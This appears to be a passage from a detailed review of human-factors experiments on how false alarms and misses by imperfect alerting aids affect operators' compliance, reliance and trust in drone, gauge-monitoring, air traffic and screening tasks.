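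These figures fit the prediction that misses reduce reliance, but the evidence is weaker than that for the cry-wolf delay. The overall difference between the groups in targets found was marginal (p = .10), and the difference in search time was not significant. Operators' gaze on the gauges differed between the two unreliable aids at p = .03, and their gaze on the search image differed at p = .06, again apparently in one-sided tests.

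How much pilots looked at the image does not explain the search results well either. Pilots with the perfect aid looked at the image more than unaided pilots did, yet found slightly fewer targets (82% against 89%). Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at it only 4.5 percentage points less than unaided pilots but found 28 percentage points fewer targets. Chance could produce such a mismatch in groups this small, or pilots worried about the gauges may have searched the image less effectively even while looking at it. The gaze figures are also approximate, because the shares for the four areas of the screen add up to between 104% and 111%.

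Wickens and colleagues remark that the extra attention to the gauges did not improve the pilots' fault detection. Under low workload, however, detection had no room to improve, since even the unaided pilots caught every fault.

Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid gave the gauges 11.3% of their gaze, about as much as pilots with no aid. If the aid had affected only compliance, they should have largely ignored the gauges while it was silent, as pilots did with the perfect aid. Wickens and colleagues suspect that false alarms made pilots distrust the system in general. But this aid also missed one fault in ten, and the pilots knew it was imperfect, so some checking during silence was reasonable. Dixon and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their later test of independence by using an aid that never missed.

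### An aid for gauges, not for targets

Wickens and colleagues had three reasons for automating the gauges. Pilots generally give system monitoring a lower priority than their other tasks, which makes it a natural candidate for automation. Experts on the Army's Hunter and Shadow drones had indicated in interviews that frequent system failures were plausible. The researchers also expected the lessons to apply to other aviation alerts, such as collision warnings.

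These results are harder to apply to an aid that points out targets, because the gauges were especially quick to check. The gauges in the 2006 experiments had green and red zones, and Dixon and colleagues later wrote that reading them took very little mental effort, if any. Checking terrain is slower, which could lengthen the cry-wolf delay or lead pilots to stop checking.

Misses might also harm different tasks. In these experiments, a pilot who didn't trust the aid to catch everything had to look away from the search image to check the gauges. If the aid instead detected targets in that image, the pilot would check by searching it, and other work, such as flying the drone or watching the gauges, would suffer.

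The aids' 60% reliability is a further difficulty. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that it is below the level, which they estimate at about 70%, where such aids stop being useful. They argue that it is still realistic for some aviation alerts, which have to predict events that depend on turbulence or on what other people will do. An alert for a gauge fault does not have to make such a prediction, because the reading is already out of range when the alert is due.

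## Do false alarms do more damage than misses?

In the drone experiments, pilots with a false-alarm-prone aid usually handled faults worse than pilots with a miss-prone one. But the aid made only a few errors per pilot, and the gauges were easy to read. Dixon and colleagues (*Human Factors*, 2007) designed their gauge-fault experiment to overcome both limits, and concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. Wickens and Colcombe (*Human Factors*, 2007) reported that pilots did better with a lower alert threshold, even though it produced more false alarms.

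The harm can fall on the automated task, on the concurrent task or on both, and the two papers disagree about each.

### A gauge that took effort to read

Dixon and colleagues tested 32 students at the University of Illinois. The students used a joystick to track a moving target at the top of the screen and monitored a gauge at the bottom, where a yellow bar showed thousands and a needle showed hundreds. Two numbers above the gauge gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation, for example 5,500 and 800. The students had to work out the safe range (here 4,700 to 6,300) and press a key if the gauge's value was outside it. The ideal value and permitted deviation changed at the start of every 30-second trial.

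After 20 practice trials, each participant completed 80 more, half of which contained a fault. The aid signaled a fault with a synthesized voice that said "one". One group of eight had no aid and another had a perfect aid. The false-alarm-prone aid produced 40 hits, 32 false alarms and 8 correct rejections. The miss-prone aid produced 8 hits, 32 misses and 40 correct rejections. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect, asked them to give both tasks equal priority and paid bonuses for good performance. They excluded one participant with the miss-prone aid, whose tracking was unusually poor.

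The false-alarm-prone aid gave 72 alerts, of which 56% were true, only slightly better than a coin toss. It stayed silent in the other eight trials, always correctly. The miss-prone aid had the same accuracy with alerts and silences swapped, so its eight alerts were all true and its 72 silences were correct 56% of the time.

If anything, the false-alarm-prone aid should have been easier to use. No trial contained more than one fault or alert, so a participant could have ignored the gauge until the voice alert sounded and then read it once.

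| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' fault detection (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to respond to a fault after a true alert | 0.91 s (no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any fault or alert | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

The 2006 technical report on the experiment gives a tracking error of 98 with no aid and 131 with the perfect aid. The report probably has these two figures swapped, because it also says the perfect aid may have improved tracking, and a lower error is better. The table therefore shows 131 for no aid and 98 for the perfect aid. Either way, both figures are well below those for the faulty aids.

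### What the false alarms harmed

On the automated task, false alarms did more damage than misses. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid were less accurate than those with the miss-prone aid or no aid. Participants with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly in accuracy from those with no aid.

The rates at which participants agreed with the aid show what kinds of mistakes they made, which the d′ figures do not. These rates imply that participants with the false-alarm-prone aid caught about 93% of the faults and reported a fault in about 30% of the safe trials, while those with the miss-prone aid caught about 96% and gave false reports in 18% of safe trials. The false-alarm-prone aid thus led to more mistakes of both kinds, so it was worse here however one weighs missed faults against false reports. But most of the difference was in false reports. Participants did not start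 ignoring real faults in large numbers, unlike the busy drone pilots, who may have done so.

Misses had no detectable effect on compliance. After a true alert, participants with the miss-prone aid responded as fast as those with the perfect aid, while those with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long. But the delay was only 1.3 seconds, and participants had at least 18 seconds to respond.

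If compliance and reliance were independent, participants with the false-alarm-prone aid should have tracked as well before an alert as those with the perfect aid, because the false-alarm-prone aid's silence was always correct. Instead, their tracking error was about twice as large or more. The difference remained in trials with neither a fault nor an alert, although each participant with the false-alarm-prone aid had only eight such trials. This is the main evidence that false alarms weaken reliance as well as compliance.

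This effect does not appear in how often participants agreed with the aid when it was correctly silent. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 92% of correct silences, almost the same as the 93% in the perfect-aid group, whereas participants with the miss-prone aid agreed with 82%. These rates are consistent with the effect, because people who check the gauge during a correct silence will also agree with the aid.

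The evidence does not show that false alarms hurt the concurrent task more than misses do. Tracking error was 243 with false alarms and 182 with misses, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups had only eight and seven people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference of that size. Dixon and colleagues claim only that false alarms hurt tracking at least as much as misses do.

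Each faulty aid was also much less sensitive than the unaided participants. Its d′ was about 1.4, less than half theirs, when calculated by the researchers' method of counting a perfect score as half an error. Both aided groups would probably have done better by ignoring the aid and reading the gauge themselves. The experiment therefore measures how much a poor aid harms people who can do the job without it, and a drone operator searching for camouflaged soldiers may need more help.

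### An aid for finding military targets

In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) tested an aid that detected military targets in a drone simulator while operators also searched for them. The search was very difficult, unlike the gauge checks in the earlier drone studies. The researchers varied the aid's threshold and told operators whether to prioritize the search or a concurrent task.

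An aid that was only 60% reliable still improved performance. This conflicts with Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review of 22 studies, which estimated that such aids stop being useful below about 70% reliability. Onnasch and colleagues give the estimate's margin of error as 65% to 75%. The difficulty of the search probably explains the exception. An aid that is wrong four times in ten would help little if someone can already read a gauge almost perfectly, but it may help someone who would otherwise miss many of the targets.

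Telling operators which task to put first also affected performance, and the effect was larger when the aid was miss-prone. This would make sense if operators can choose when to make their own checks while the aid is silent, but not when to respond to its alerts. Performance got worse when the researchers directed operators' attention to the false-alarm-prone aid, so asking operators to take such an aid more seriously could backfire. The operators may have accepted more of its false alerts or spent longer investigating them.

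The distinction between compliance and reliance explained only part of the effect of moving the threshold. A 2005 technical report by the same three researchers seems to describe the same experiment. Dixon and colleagues, who cite the report, say that false alarms disrupted the concurrent task at least as much as misses did, although the pilots also had a perfect aid for the gauges. The result resembles that of the hard-gauge experiment, but here the aid detected targets.

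### A lower threshold that helped student pilots

Wickens and Colcombe's results suggest the opposite. In each of their two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, which stood in for flying. A small traffic display in the corner showed other aircraft at the same altitude. If one was going to come within three miles, the pilot had to click on it to choose which way it should turn. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, 80 in each 14-minute condition.

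The researchers told the pilots to put slightly more emphasis on tracking. They also said that the conflict-detection aid might both raise false alarms and miss conflicts. It made ten of each error in the first experiment. In the second, a lower threshold produced 16 false alarms and four misses.

Average tracking error fell from 274 to 245 with the lower threshold, as Wickens and Colcombe had predicted. The evidence for this drop is modest. They report a p-value of .05, but they calculated it with two degrees of freedom, which suits a comparison of three groups. For two groups of 12, the same test statistic would give a p-value of about .09.

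Accuracy improved far more: the pilots' d′ for detecting conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38, while the aid's d′ rose only from 1.33 to 1.54. Wickens and Colcombe attribute part of the gain to slower, better-informed responses, but overall response times did not differ significantly between the experiments, and they concede that the size of the improvement remains unexplained. They ran the two experiments separately, with different pilots, so some other difference between the groups may have contributed, although the pilots had similar flying experience and backgrounds.

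It is less clear whether the extra false alarms weakened compliance. In the second experiment, pilots responded about a second later, but only when tracking was easy or when the alert had three levels instead of two. Wickens and Colcombe count this as a cry-wolf effect. They also measured compliance and reliance more directly, by comparing response times to conflicts the aid detected with response times to those it missed. With the ordinary two-level alert, compliance and reliance were both higher at the lower threshold. The pilots appear to have depended more on the aid in general, perhaps because it had become slightly more accurate.

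The extra alerts began to interrupt the pilots. The aid gave some alerts as a red border around the traffic display and others as a spoken "conflict, conflict". In the first experiment, pilots tracked equally well with either, and detected conflicts more accurately with the voice. In the second, tracking error was 250 with the voice and 239 with the border, a marginally significant difference. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that a voice draws attention away from the current task, and that this matters more as alerts become more frequent.

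### An alert that can say "maybe"

Showing how certain each alert is may soften the effect of false alarms. In half of the sessions, Wickens and Colcombe added a middle alert level, an amber border or a spoken "traffic, traffic", for aircraft that would pass three or four miles away. Three miles counted as a conflict and four did not, so these were the hardest cases to judge. They expected pilots to interrupt their tracking promptly for a serious alert and to deal with the middle level when they had time.

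The three-level alert gave no overall benefit at either threshold. In the first experiment, it increased average tracking error (282 against 265), mainly because of the visual version. Pilots responded faster with it when tracking was easy but more slowly when tracking was hard. In the second experiment, when tracking was hard, the alert lowered pilots' accuracy and the visual version slowed their responses.

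An amber border may have demanded more thought, because a pilot who saw it still had to decide whether the aircraft was a threat, and had less attention for that decision when the cursor was hard to control. Wickens and Colcombe note that earlier studies had found benefits from alerts of this kind, so their result is evidence against this version more than against such alerts in general.

### What later experiments add

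Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied what operators do when they can check an alert, and what they give up by checking. In four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant. An aid detected containers of substandard product, while the students also did mental arithmetic to order chemicals. The aid always caught 80% of the bad containers and gave an alert for 40% of the good ones. By changing how many containers were bad, the researchers varied the share of alerts that were true (PPV) from 10% to 90%. As PPV rose, the share of silences that were correct (NPV) fell from 98% to 41%.

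In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alert was true. When half or fewer of the alerts were true, 16 of 35 participants ignored more than 90% of them. This is a severe cry-wolf effect, but ignoring alerts was also sensible when most were false, because misses and false alarms carried the same penalty.

In the second experiment, participants could check a container against accurate raw data, which took about eight seconds and kept them from the arithmetic. The extreme cry-wolf effect disappeared. Even when 90% of the alerts were false, participants checked nearly all of them, and 98% of their decisions after an alert were correct. When 30% were false, participants accepted more alerts without checking, so only 82% of these decisions were correct.

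False alarms now interfered with the concurrent task. When half or fewer of the alerts were true, participants completed an average of 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment, where checking was impossible. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference to how often people checked alerts, but adding a third task did. With three tasks and 90% of the alerts false, participants ignored most alerts, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them. A busy operator may therefore show a strong cry-wolf effect with an aid whose alerts the same person would check carefully when less busy.

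A small rise in misses could also change behaviour. In the second experiment, participants almost never checked a container when the alarm was silent if its negative predictive value (NPV) was 98%, but they checked about 40% of the time when NPV was 93%. Manzey and colleagues suggest that a few misses may weaken reliance more than false alarms weaken compliance. They found no obvious sign that false alarms affected reliance, although they had not designed the experiments to test this.

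Schuler's pooled analysis of earlier studies points in the same direction. People checked more often as an aid's predictive values fell, and the rise was steeper after silence (slope −.90 against NPV) than after alerts (−.52 against PPV). The difference between the slopes was only marginally significant (p = .08). If it is real, misses could add a lot of checking for an operator whose aid is usually silent, because most of the checks would follow silences.

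Later comparisons of the two kinds of aid also found a cry-wolf delay. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, participants in a simulated baggage-screening task reported targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one. The experiment followed up an earlier finding that false alarms can lead people to use an aid less even when the two kinds of error look alike.

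Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, found that false alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts after matching how noticeable the two errors were. Their 68 participants did a drone-monitoring task with an aid that detected possible collisions. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, lists four versions of the aid. One was perfect, and the other three were 70% reliable, with errors that leaned towards false alarms, towards misses or neither way. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one.

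This pattern does not support the idea that false alarms are worse in every respect. But Jackson and colleagues measured compliance and reliance by agreement rates, which partly reflect the aid's own accuracy. Agreement rates also do not measure how much time participants spent checking, which is where Dixon and colleagues found the unexpected harm. Yamani adds that error rates of around 30% are unrealistically high for the highly automated aircraft the research is meant to inform.

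### What decides which error costs more

The hard-gauge experiment and the air traffic experiments had conflicting results partly because their comparisons were very different. Each column below shows what changed as the aid's errors shifted from misses towards false alarms.

| Measure | Gauge faults | Air traffic conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the aid | 32 misses → 32 false alarms | 10 of each → 4 misses and 16 false alarms |
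| Alerts in 80 events | 8 → 72 | 46 → 58 |
| PPV | 100% → 56% | 78% → 72% |
| NPV | 56% → 100% | 71% → 82% |
| Operators' detection (d′) | 2.61 → 2.04 | 1.89 → 3.38 |
| Tracking error | 182 → 243 | 274 → 245 |

The air traffic counts are for the two-level alert, while the pilots' results average over both types. The tracking scores come from different tasks, so only the direction of change is comparable.

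Wickens and Colcombe tested a modest change, which lowered PPV by six percentage points, raised NPV by 11 points, and produced a quarter more alerts. Dixon and colleagues' participants faced nine times as many alerts, and almost half of them were false. The two results are compatible if fewer misses make up for a few extra false alarms but not for a great many. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their advice to aids whose alerts are mostly false. They also never tested an aid that made more misses than false alarms, so their experiments cannot show how bad such an aid would have been.

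The number of alerts may matter apart from how many are false, since even a true alert interrupts the operator. Neither paper separates the two effects, because in both, the aid with more false alarms also gave more alerts. An experiment could separate them by playing extra, harmless sounds to the miss-prone group until both groups heard the same number.

Raw data that are hard to read can make either false alarms or misses more damaging. When a gauge is hard to read, each false alarm takes more effort to check, and operators who check in a hurry may accept some that they should reject. Watching the gauge while the aid is silent also takes more effort. Dixon and colleagues' participants caught about 95% of the faults their miss-prone aid failed to announce, which limited the harm that misses could do. Misses could easily do more damage when a drone operator is watching a wooded hillside than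 they did with a gauge, because a soldier the aid has missed may be out of view by the time an operator who looked away looks back.

Finally, the answer depends on which task has priority. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots were told to favour tracking slightly, and an aid that rarely misses helps in that situation because pilots can concentrate on flying while it is silent. Dixon and colleagues' students had to treat both tasks equally, and Wickens, Dixon and Johnson found that paying more attention to a false-alarm-prone aid made matters worse. An operator whose main job is steering the vehicle may therefore be better off with some extra false alarms, if the alerts are few enough to check and usually true.

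## Why do false alarms also weaken trust in silence?

In the hard-gauge experiment, participants with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked badly even while it was silent, although its silence was always correct. Dixon and colleagues suggested three reasons, and later researchers added a fourth.

The false-alarm-prone aid interrupted participants in nearly every trial, but the researchers measured tracking only before the alert in each trial, at least 18 seconds after any alert in the previous one. The interruptions could therefore explain the poor tracking only if their effects lasted that long, or if participants were bracing for the next alert.

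Participants may instead have worked out the safe range and read the gauge early because they expected to doubt the alert and wanted to judge it sooner. Their poor tracking would then have come from distrust of the alerts, not of the silence. But Dixon and colleagues point out that these participants took longer to respond than the others, although they may have read the gauge early and then checked it again.

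False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. An operator who checks a false alert sees at once that nothing is wrong, but may learn of a miss much later or never. Operators might then decide that the aid is generally error-prone and stop trusting its silence too.

Wiczorek and colleagues also raised the possibility that people fear missing a target more than responding needlessly. If so, any doubt about the aid, whatever its source, would make them check for targets while the aid is silent, because that is when they could miss one.

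More than one of these explanations may be true, but each predicts different limits to the effect.

| Explanation | When false alarms should stop weakening reliance |
|---|---|
| Every alert interrupts | When all operators get the same number of alerts |
| Operators prepare for doubtful alerts | When they cannot see the raw data in advance |
| False alarms are easier to notice | When both errors are equally visible |
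| Operators fear misses more | When a miss costs no more than a needless response |
| Operators have one general level of trust | Never, and misses should weaken compliance too |

### One kind of trust or two?

The last row of the table is part of a wider dispute over whether operators trust an aid's alerts and its silence separately, as in the two-process account. In the one-process account, an operator has a single level of trust in the aid, and both compliance and reliance rise and fall with it.

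Dixon and colleagues found that misses weakened reliance but had no detectable effect on compliance, a pattern psychologists call a single dissociation. This pattern seems to require two kinds of trust, but Dixon and colleagues acknowledge, citing a 1988 paper by Dunn and Kirsner, that it does not rule out a single kind.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that participants' trust was 10 out of 10 with the perfect aid, 7 with the miss-prone aid and 3 with the false-alarm-prone aid. Suppose also that people leave the gauge alone only when their trust is above 8, but respond promptly to alerts whenever it is above 5. Tracking would then suffer with both faulty aids, while responses would slow down only with the false-alarm-prone one. This matches the pattern in the experiment, so a single kind of trust could explain it.

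Stronger evidence for two processes would be a pair of aids where operators comply more with one and rely more on the other, because a single level of trust cannot be both higher and lower for the same aid. The agreement rates in Dixon and colleagues' and Jackson and colleagues' experiments show this pattern, but they are not conclusive because they partly reflect what people saw when they checked for themselves.

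Stephen Rice addressed the dispute in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009). Participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that indicated whether it had detected one. Its reliability ranged from 55% to 100%, and its errors were either false alarms or misses. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance. Rice concluded that each type of error mainly affects one response but also affects the other.

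*Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Rice and Hunt, 2009) compared four models of trust using a similar task, in which participants looked for enemy targets in a series of images. It concluded that only a model with more than one process could explain the participants' behaviour.

In Rice's experiment, both false alarms and misses had spillover effects, but Dixon and colleagues found spillover only for false alarms. The difference may arise because Rice's aid gave an explicit message when it detected no weapon, which made a miss a visible mistake, whereas the aid used by Dixon and colleagues stayed silent when it detected nothing.

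Rice and McCarley's *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011) supports this reading. In their target-detection task, false alarms again reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. The imbalance shrank when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages.

### Making both errors equally visible

Wiczorek and colleagues designed their 2012 experiment to remove the difference in visibility between false alarms and misses. In their digit-search task, the aid gave either a red "threat" or a green "no threat" cue before every image, so it was never silent. The students learned after each answer whether they had been right, which made a wrong green cue as easy to discover as a wrong red one.

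The design also rules out two of the other explanations, though the researchers do not stress this. Every student saw one cue per image, so false alarms caused no extra interruptions. The cue came before the image, so nobody could inspect the image first.

Each of the four groups of 15 students had a different aid. The researchers used the two aids that differed in NPV to test compliance, and the two that differed in PPV to test reliance. The error counts below follow from these PPVs and NPVs, given that half of the images contained a 3.

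| Response tested | PPV | NPV | Misses per 100 images | False alarms per 100 images | Aid's d′ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 90% | 75% | 15 | 4 | 1.93 | Present |
| Compliance | 90% | 95% | 2 | 5 | 3.03 | Present, no significant difference |
| Reliance | 75% | 90% | 4 | 15 | 1.93 | None |
| Reliance | 95% | 90% | 5 | 2 | 3.03 | Present |

Reliance depended on how often the red cues were wrong, F(1, 28) = 9.90, p = .004, but compliance hardly depended on how often the green cues were wrong. With the 75% PPV aid, students were no more inclined to answer "no threat" after a green cue than without a cue, even though nine in ten green cues were correct. They did rely on the aid with the higher PPV, although it missed slightly more targets.

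Response times show the same pattern, but less strongly. When students correctly judged an image to be free of targets, a green cue made them 0.94 seconds faster with the 95% PPV aid and 0.42 seconds faster with the 75% one. The smaller gain is more than twice its standard error of 0.16 seconds, so by this measure students still relied somewhat on the 75% aid's green cues. Their confidence ratings showed no such effect.

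Making alerts and all-clear messages equally visible did not remove the effect, so Wiczorek and colleagues reject the simple salience explanation, in which false alarms weaken reliance only because people notice them more easily. They leave open the possibility that people pay more attention to alerts than to all-clear messages even when both are equally easy to see.

Half of the argument rests on finding no change in compliance, and with 15 students per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. Raising either predictive value also improved the aid overall, from a d′ of 1.93 to 3.03, so students may have relied more on the 95% PPV aid because it was better in general and not because it raised fewer false alarms. The better aid in the compliance test did not detectably raise compliance, which counts against this explanation, but someone who believes in a single kind of trust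 could reply that compliance is harder to change.

A green cue also differs from silence. A gunner whose cueing belt does not vibrate gets no message to believe or doubt, and gets feedback afterwards only if an enemy appears.

Other experiments that matched the two errors found less of an imbalance. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a 2006 comparison by Madhavan and colleagues, in which easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects on trust. The matched errors in Jackson and colleagues' experiment also affected trust similarly. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* found no general imbalance between the errors in response times or accuracy on a simulated baggage-screening task. These results do not directly contradict those of Wiczorek and colleagues, because trust ratings and overall accuracy can stay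 level while people change how they treat an all-clear.

### Fear of missing a target

The scoring in the 2012 experiment gave students no reason to fear misses more than false alarms. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for either kind of mistake. If they did fear misses more, something other than the scoring must have caused it, perhaps the word "threat" or the task's resemblance to airport screening.

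In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) gave 72 students a similar search for the digit 3, varying the cover story but not the scoring. Half believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system that gave red "target" and green "no target" cues. The others believed they were sorting cells into "tissue A" and "tissue B" with a decision aid that used two shades of blue. Each image appeared for one second, and students could give up 2 points to see it again for three seconds before answering.

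One of the three aids had a PPV and an NPV of 80%. The false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 80%, and the miss-prone aid had a PPV of 80% and an NPV of 60%.

With the false-alarm-prone aid, students who thought they were screening for cancer often re-checked after both alarms and all-clears. Those who thought they were sorting tissue re-checked much less. False alarms led to extra checking of all-clears only when the task sounded dangerous, as the fear explanation predicts. The same points were at stake in both groups, so the difference must have come only from how the task was described.

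Students also re-checked more after "no target" cues than after "target" cues overall (p < .001), even with the aid whose two cues were equally trustworthy. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as evidence that people are reluctant to risk a miss. A simpler possibility is that students were less sure after a one-second glance that a target was absent, because they could confirm a target by spotting one 3 but had to read all nine blurred digits to rule it out. This could also explain why the difference persisted in the tissue-sorting version.

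Difficulty alone does not explain why the cancer story increased re-checking more after "no target" cues than after "target" cues. The fear explanation is also incomplete, because the story made little difference to students with the other two aids. Each combination of aid and story had an average of only 12 students, so some of this pattern may be due to chance. Wiczorek and Meyer say their evidence favours the fear explanation but does not settle the question.

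### Distrust that spreads to other aids

If operators form a general opinion of their equipment, errors by one aid should reduce their trust in other aids that have made no mistakes. Researchers call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust, in which operators judge each aid separately.

Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested the two ideas with 36 participants who did a tracking task that simulated a drone flight while monitoring two gauges. Each gauge had its own aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants tended to treat the aids as a single system. But with only two gauges, a poor aid is half of the equipment, so some general suspicion is understandable. A later experiment with four gauges, only one of which had a faulty aid, gave similar results.

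In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used a simulated aviation task with eight gauges. Each gauge had an aid that advised participants about system failures. One aid was 70% reliable and made either false alarms or misses, while the other seven were perfect. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice describe the same arrangement in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013).

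False alarms and misses by one aid both made participants trust the seven perfect aids less. False alarms reduced trust more than misses did, and they lowered both compliance and reliance. An operator who knows only that one aid is faulty has some reason to suspect the others, particularly if they look alike. Reacting more strongly to false alarms is harder to justify, since neither kind of error by one aid predicted how the other seven would perform.

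These results support the idea that trust has a general component. They also suggest that a drone operator might start ignoring a reliable engine warning because the target detector keeps raising false alarms. However, all eight aids in this experiment monitored gauges, and distrust may spread less between aids that do different jobs.

### Does trust cause the behaviour?

Both accounts assume that errors change behaviour by changing trust. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that compliance and reliance are defined purely as observable behaviour, and trust need not cause them. Trust and behaviour do not always change together. When U.S. Air Force pilots tested a missile warning sensor in an F-16 simulator, their trust fell as false alarms increased, but even pilots who trusted it little preferred some automation to switching it off.

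Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested whether trust explains this effect. Eighty-eight participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to an alarm system in a secondary task. Each participant used one system that was 90% reliable and another that was 60% reliable. Half the participants had systems prone to false alarms, and the other half had systems prone to misses. The researchers also divided participants into high-risk and low-risk groups.

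Their results match the independence prediction. More false alarms lowered compliance but not reliance, and more misses lowered reliance but not compliance. This is hard to reconcile with Dixon and colleagues' finding, which came from far fewer people but was statistically significant (p < .01).

Chancey and Handley then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Trust ratings accounted for part of the link between false alarms and compliance. The evidence favoured trust playing no such role in the link between misses and reliance. They concluded that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust.

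This raises a third possibility in the dispute, that there are two processes and only one involves trust. An operator who hears an alert faces an obvious decision about whether to believe it. Silence prompts no such decision, so the operator may just get into the habit of checking more often when faults have gone unannounced.

In the high-risk group, however, false alarms were indirectly linked to reliance through participants' ratings of the system's "process", meaning how it works. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, reports that the chain began with ratings of how well the system performed. An indirect link can exist without a detectable overall effect, for example if something else offsets it. This link appeared only when participants faced a higher risk, which fits the idea that danger makes people generalise from false alarms to silence.

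Mediation analysis cannot prove that trust caused these effects, because the researchers controlled the errors but not the trust. Participants who had stopped complying might have rated the system lower to match their behaviour. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, which used a similar flight task with 44 participants, trust partly explained why people agreed more with a more reliable system. It did not explain differences in reaction time or between the two kinds of error.

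### Modelling how people use a cue

Mathematical models can make the dispute more precise. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tests Robinson and Sorkin's 1985 model, in which an operator needs less evidence to report a target after an alert and more after an all-clear, but adjusts this threshold less than would be ideal.

When targets are present half of the time and both mistakes cost the same, the model can be written with a number k for the share of the ideal shift that the operator makes:

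Criterion after an alert = −k × ln(PPV / (1 − PPV)) / d′

Criterion after an all-clear = k × ln(NPV / (1 − NPV)) / d′

Here d′ is the operator's own sensitivity. An ideal operator has a k of 1, and one who ignores the aid has a k of 0. The same k applies to both cues on a one-process account, while each cue has its own k on a two-process account.

In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, students with the two weaker aids had an average unaided d′ of about 1.4 by the third block. With an NPV of 90%, their ideal shift after a green cue was about 1.6, whatever the PPV. Students with the 75% PPV aid made no shift, so their k after a green cue was close to 0. If people have only one k, these students should have ignored the red cues too. Wiczorek and colleagues reported compliance only for the groups in which NPV varied, so their published results don't show whether these students did.

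The students' shifts were too small, and this hurt their performance. In the last block, students with the two better aids averaged a d′ of 2.39, while the aids alone had a d′ of 3.03. With the two weaker aids, the students averaged 1.46 and the aids alone had 1.93. Students in every group would have done better by copying the cue every time.

Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, propose a different model, in which people attend to how often an aid alerts and not to which errors it makes. They attribute this partly to their experiment's simple rewards, which did not explicitly penalize trusting the aid. If operators elsewhere do the same, the apparent effect of false alarms may be an effect of frequent alerts. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, the 75% PPV aid gave a red cue for about 62 images in 100 and the 95% PPV aid for about 47, so the aid with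 the larger share of false alerts also alerted more often. However, more frequent alerts did not weaken reliance on Wickens and Colcombe's two-level traffic alert, perhaps because most of its alerts were true and it missed fewer conflicts.

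## Does an operator's attentional control decide which error hurts more?

False alarms may do more harm to some operators and misses to others. Group averages can hide this difference, and experiments could disagree because they tested different people. Chen and Terrence explored this possibility in their 2008 Army report, using the 24 students who acted as a tank gunner, operated a robot and answered radio questions. They looked at perceived attentional control (PAC), a person's own rating of how well they focus and shift attention.

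The aid detected enemy soldiers around the gunner's vehicle and made eight errors per drive, either all false alarms or all misses.

The journal version, *Effects of imperfect automation and individual differences on concurrent performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2009), reaches the same conclusion as the Army report. The false-alarm-prone aid was more harmful than the miss-prone aid for people with high PAC, and the reverse was true for people with low PAC.

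### Three robot tasks

In the easiest of the three robot tasks, participants watched the robot's video and called out any of the 20 targets (5 enemies and 15 civilians) along its route. In the other two, examining still images and steering the robot, they also had to mark each target on a map, label it and send a report.

The table shows the average share of targets that participants found, and of radio questions they answered correctly.

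| Robot task | Aid | Enemies near the gunner | Civilians near the gunner | Robot's targets | Radio answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch video | False-alarm-prone | 78% | 33% | 91% | 80% |
| Watch video | Miss-prone | 61% | 58% | 91% | 87% |
| Examine images | False-alarm-prone | 55% | 44% | 64% | 77% |
| Examine images | Miss-prone | 53% | 47% | 74% | 81% |
| Steer | False-alarm-prone | 64% | 32% | 77% | 78% |
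| Steer | Miss-prone | 50% | 41% | 64% | 81% |

Participants found more enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid in all three tasks, but fewer civilians. Chen and Terrence again treated the number of uncued civilians found as a sign of attention to the gunnery screen. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid seem to have looked at that screen less, which they could do because this aid never missed an enemy. The measure is indirect, however, since a gunner busy shooting at enemies also has less time to report civilians.

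In the robot task, participants did better with the false-alarm-prone aid when steering the robot and with the miss-prone aid when examining images. The type of aid made no difference when they only watched video. Chen and Terrence suggest that misses harm a concurrent task only when it is demanding enough. This would explain why the type of aid made no difference in the easiest task, but not why the miss-prone group did ten percentage points better with the images.

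### The crossover

Chen and Terrence divided the participants into two groups of 12, one with lower PAC and one with higher, and tested whether the difference between the aids depended on PAC. Such a dependence is called an interaction, and it is a crossover interaction if each group does better with a different aid.

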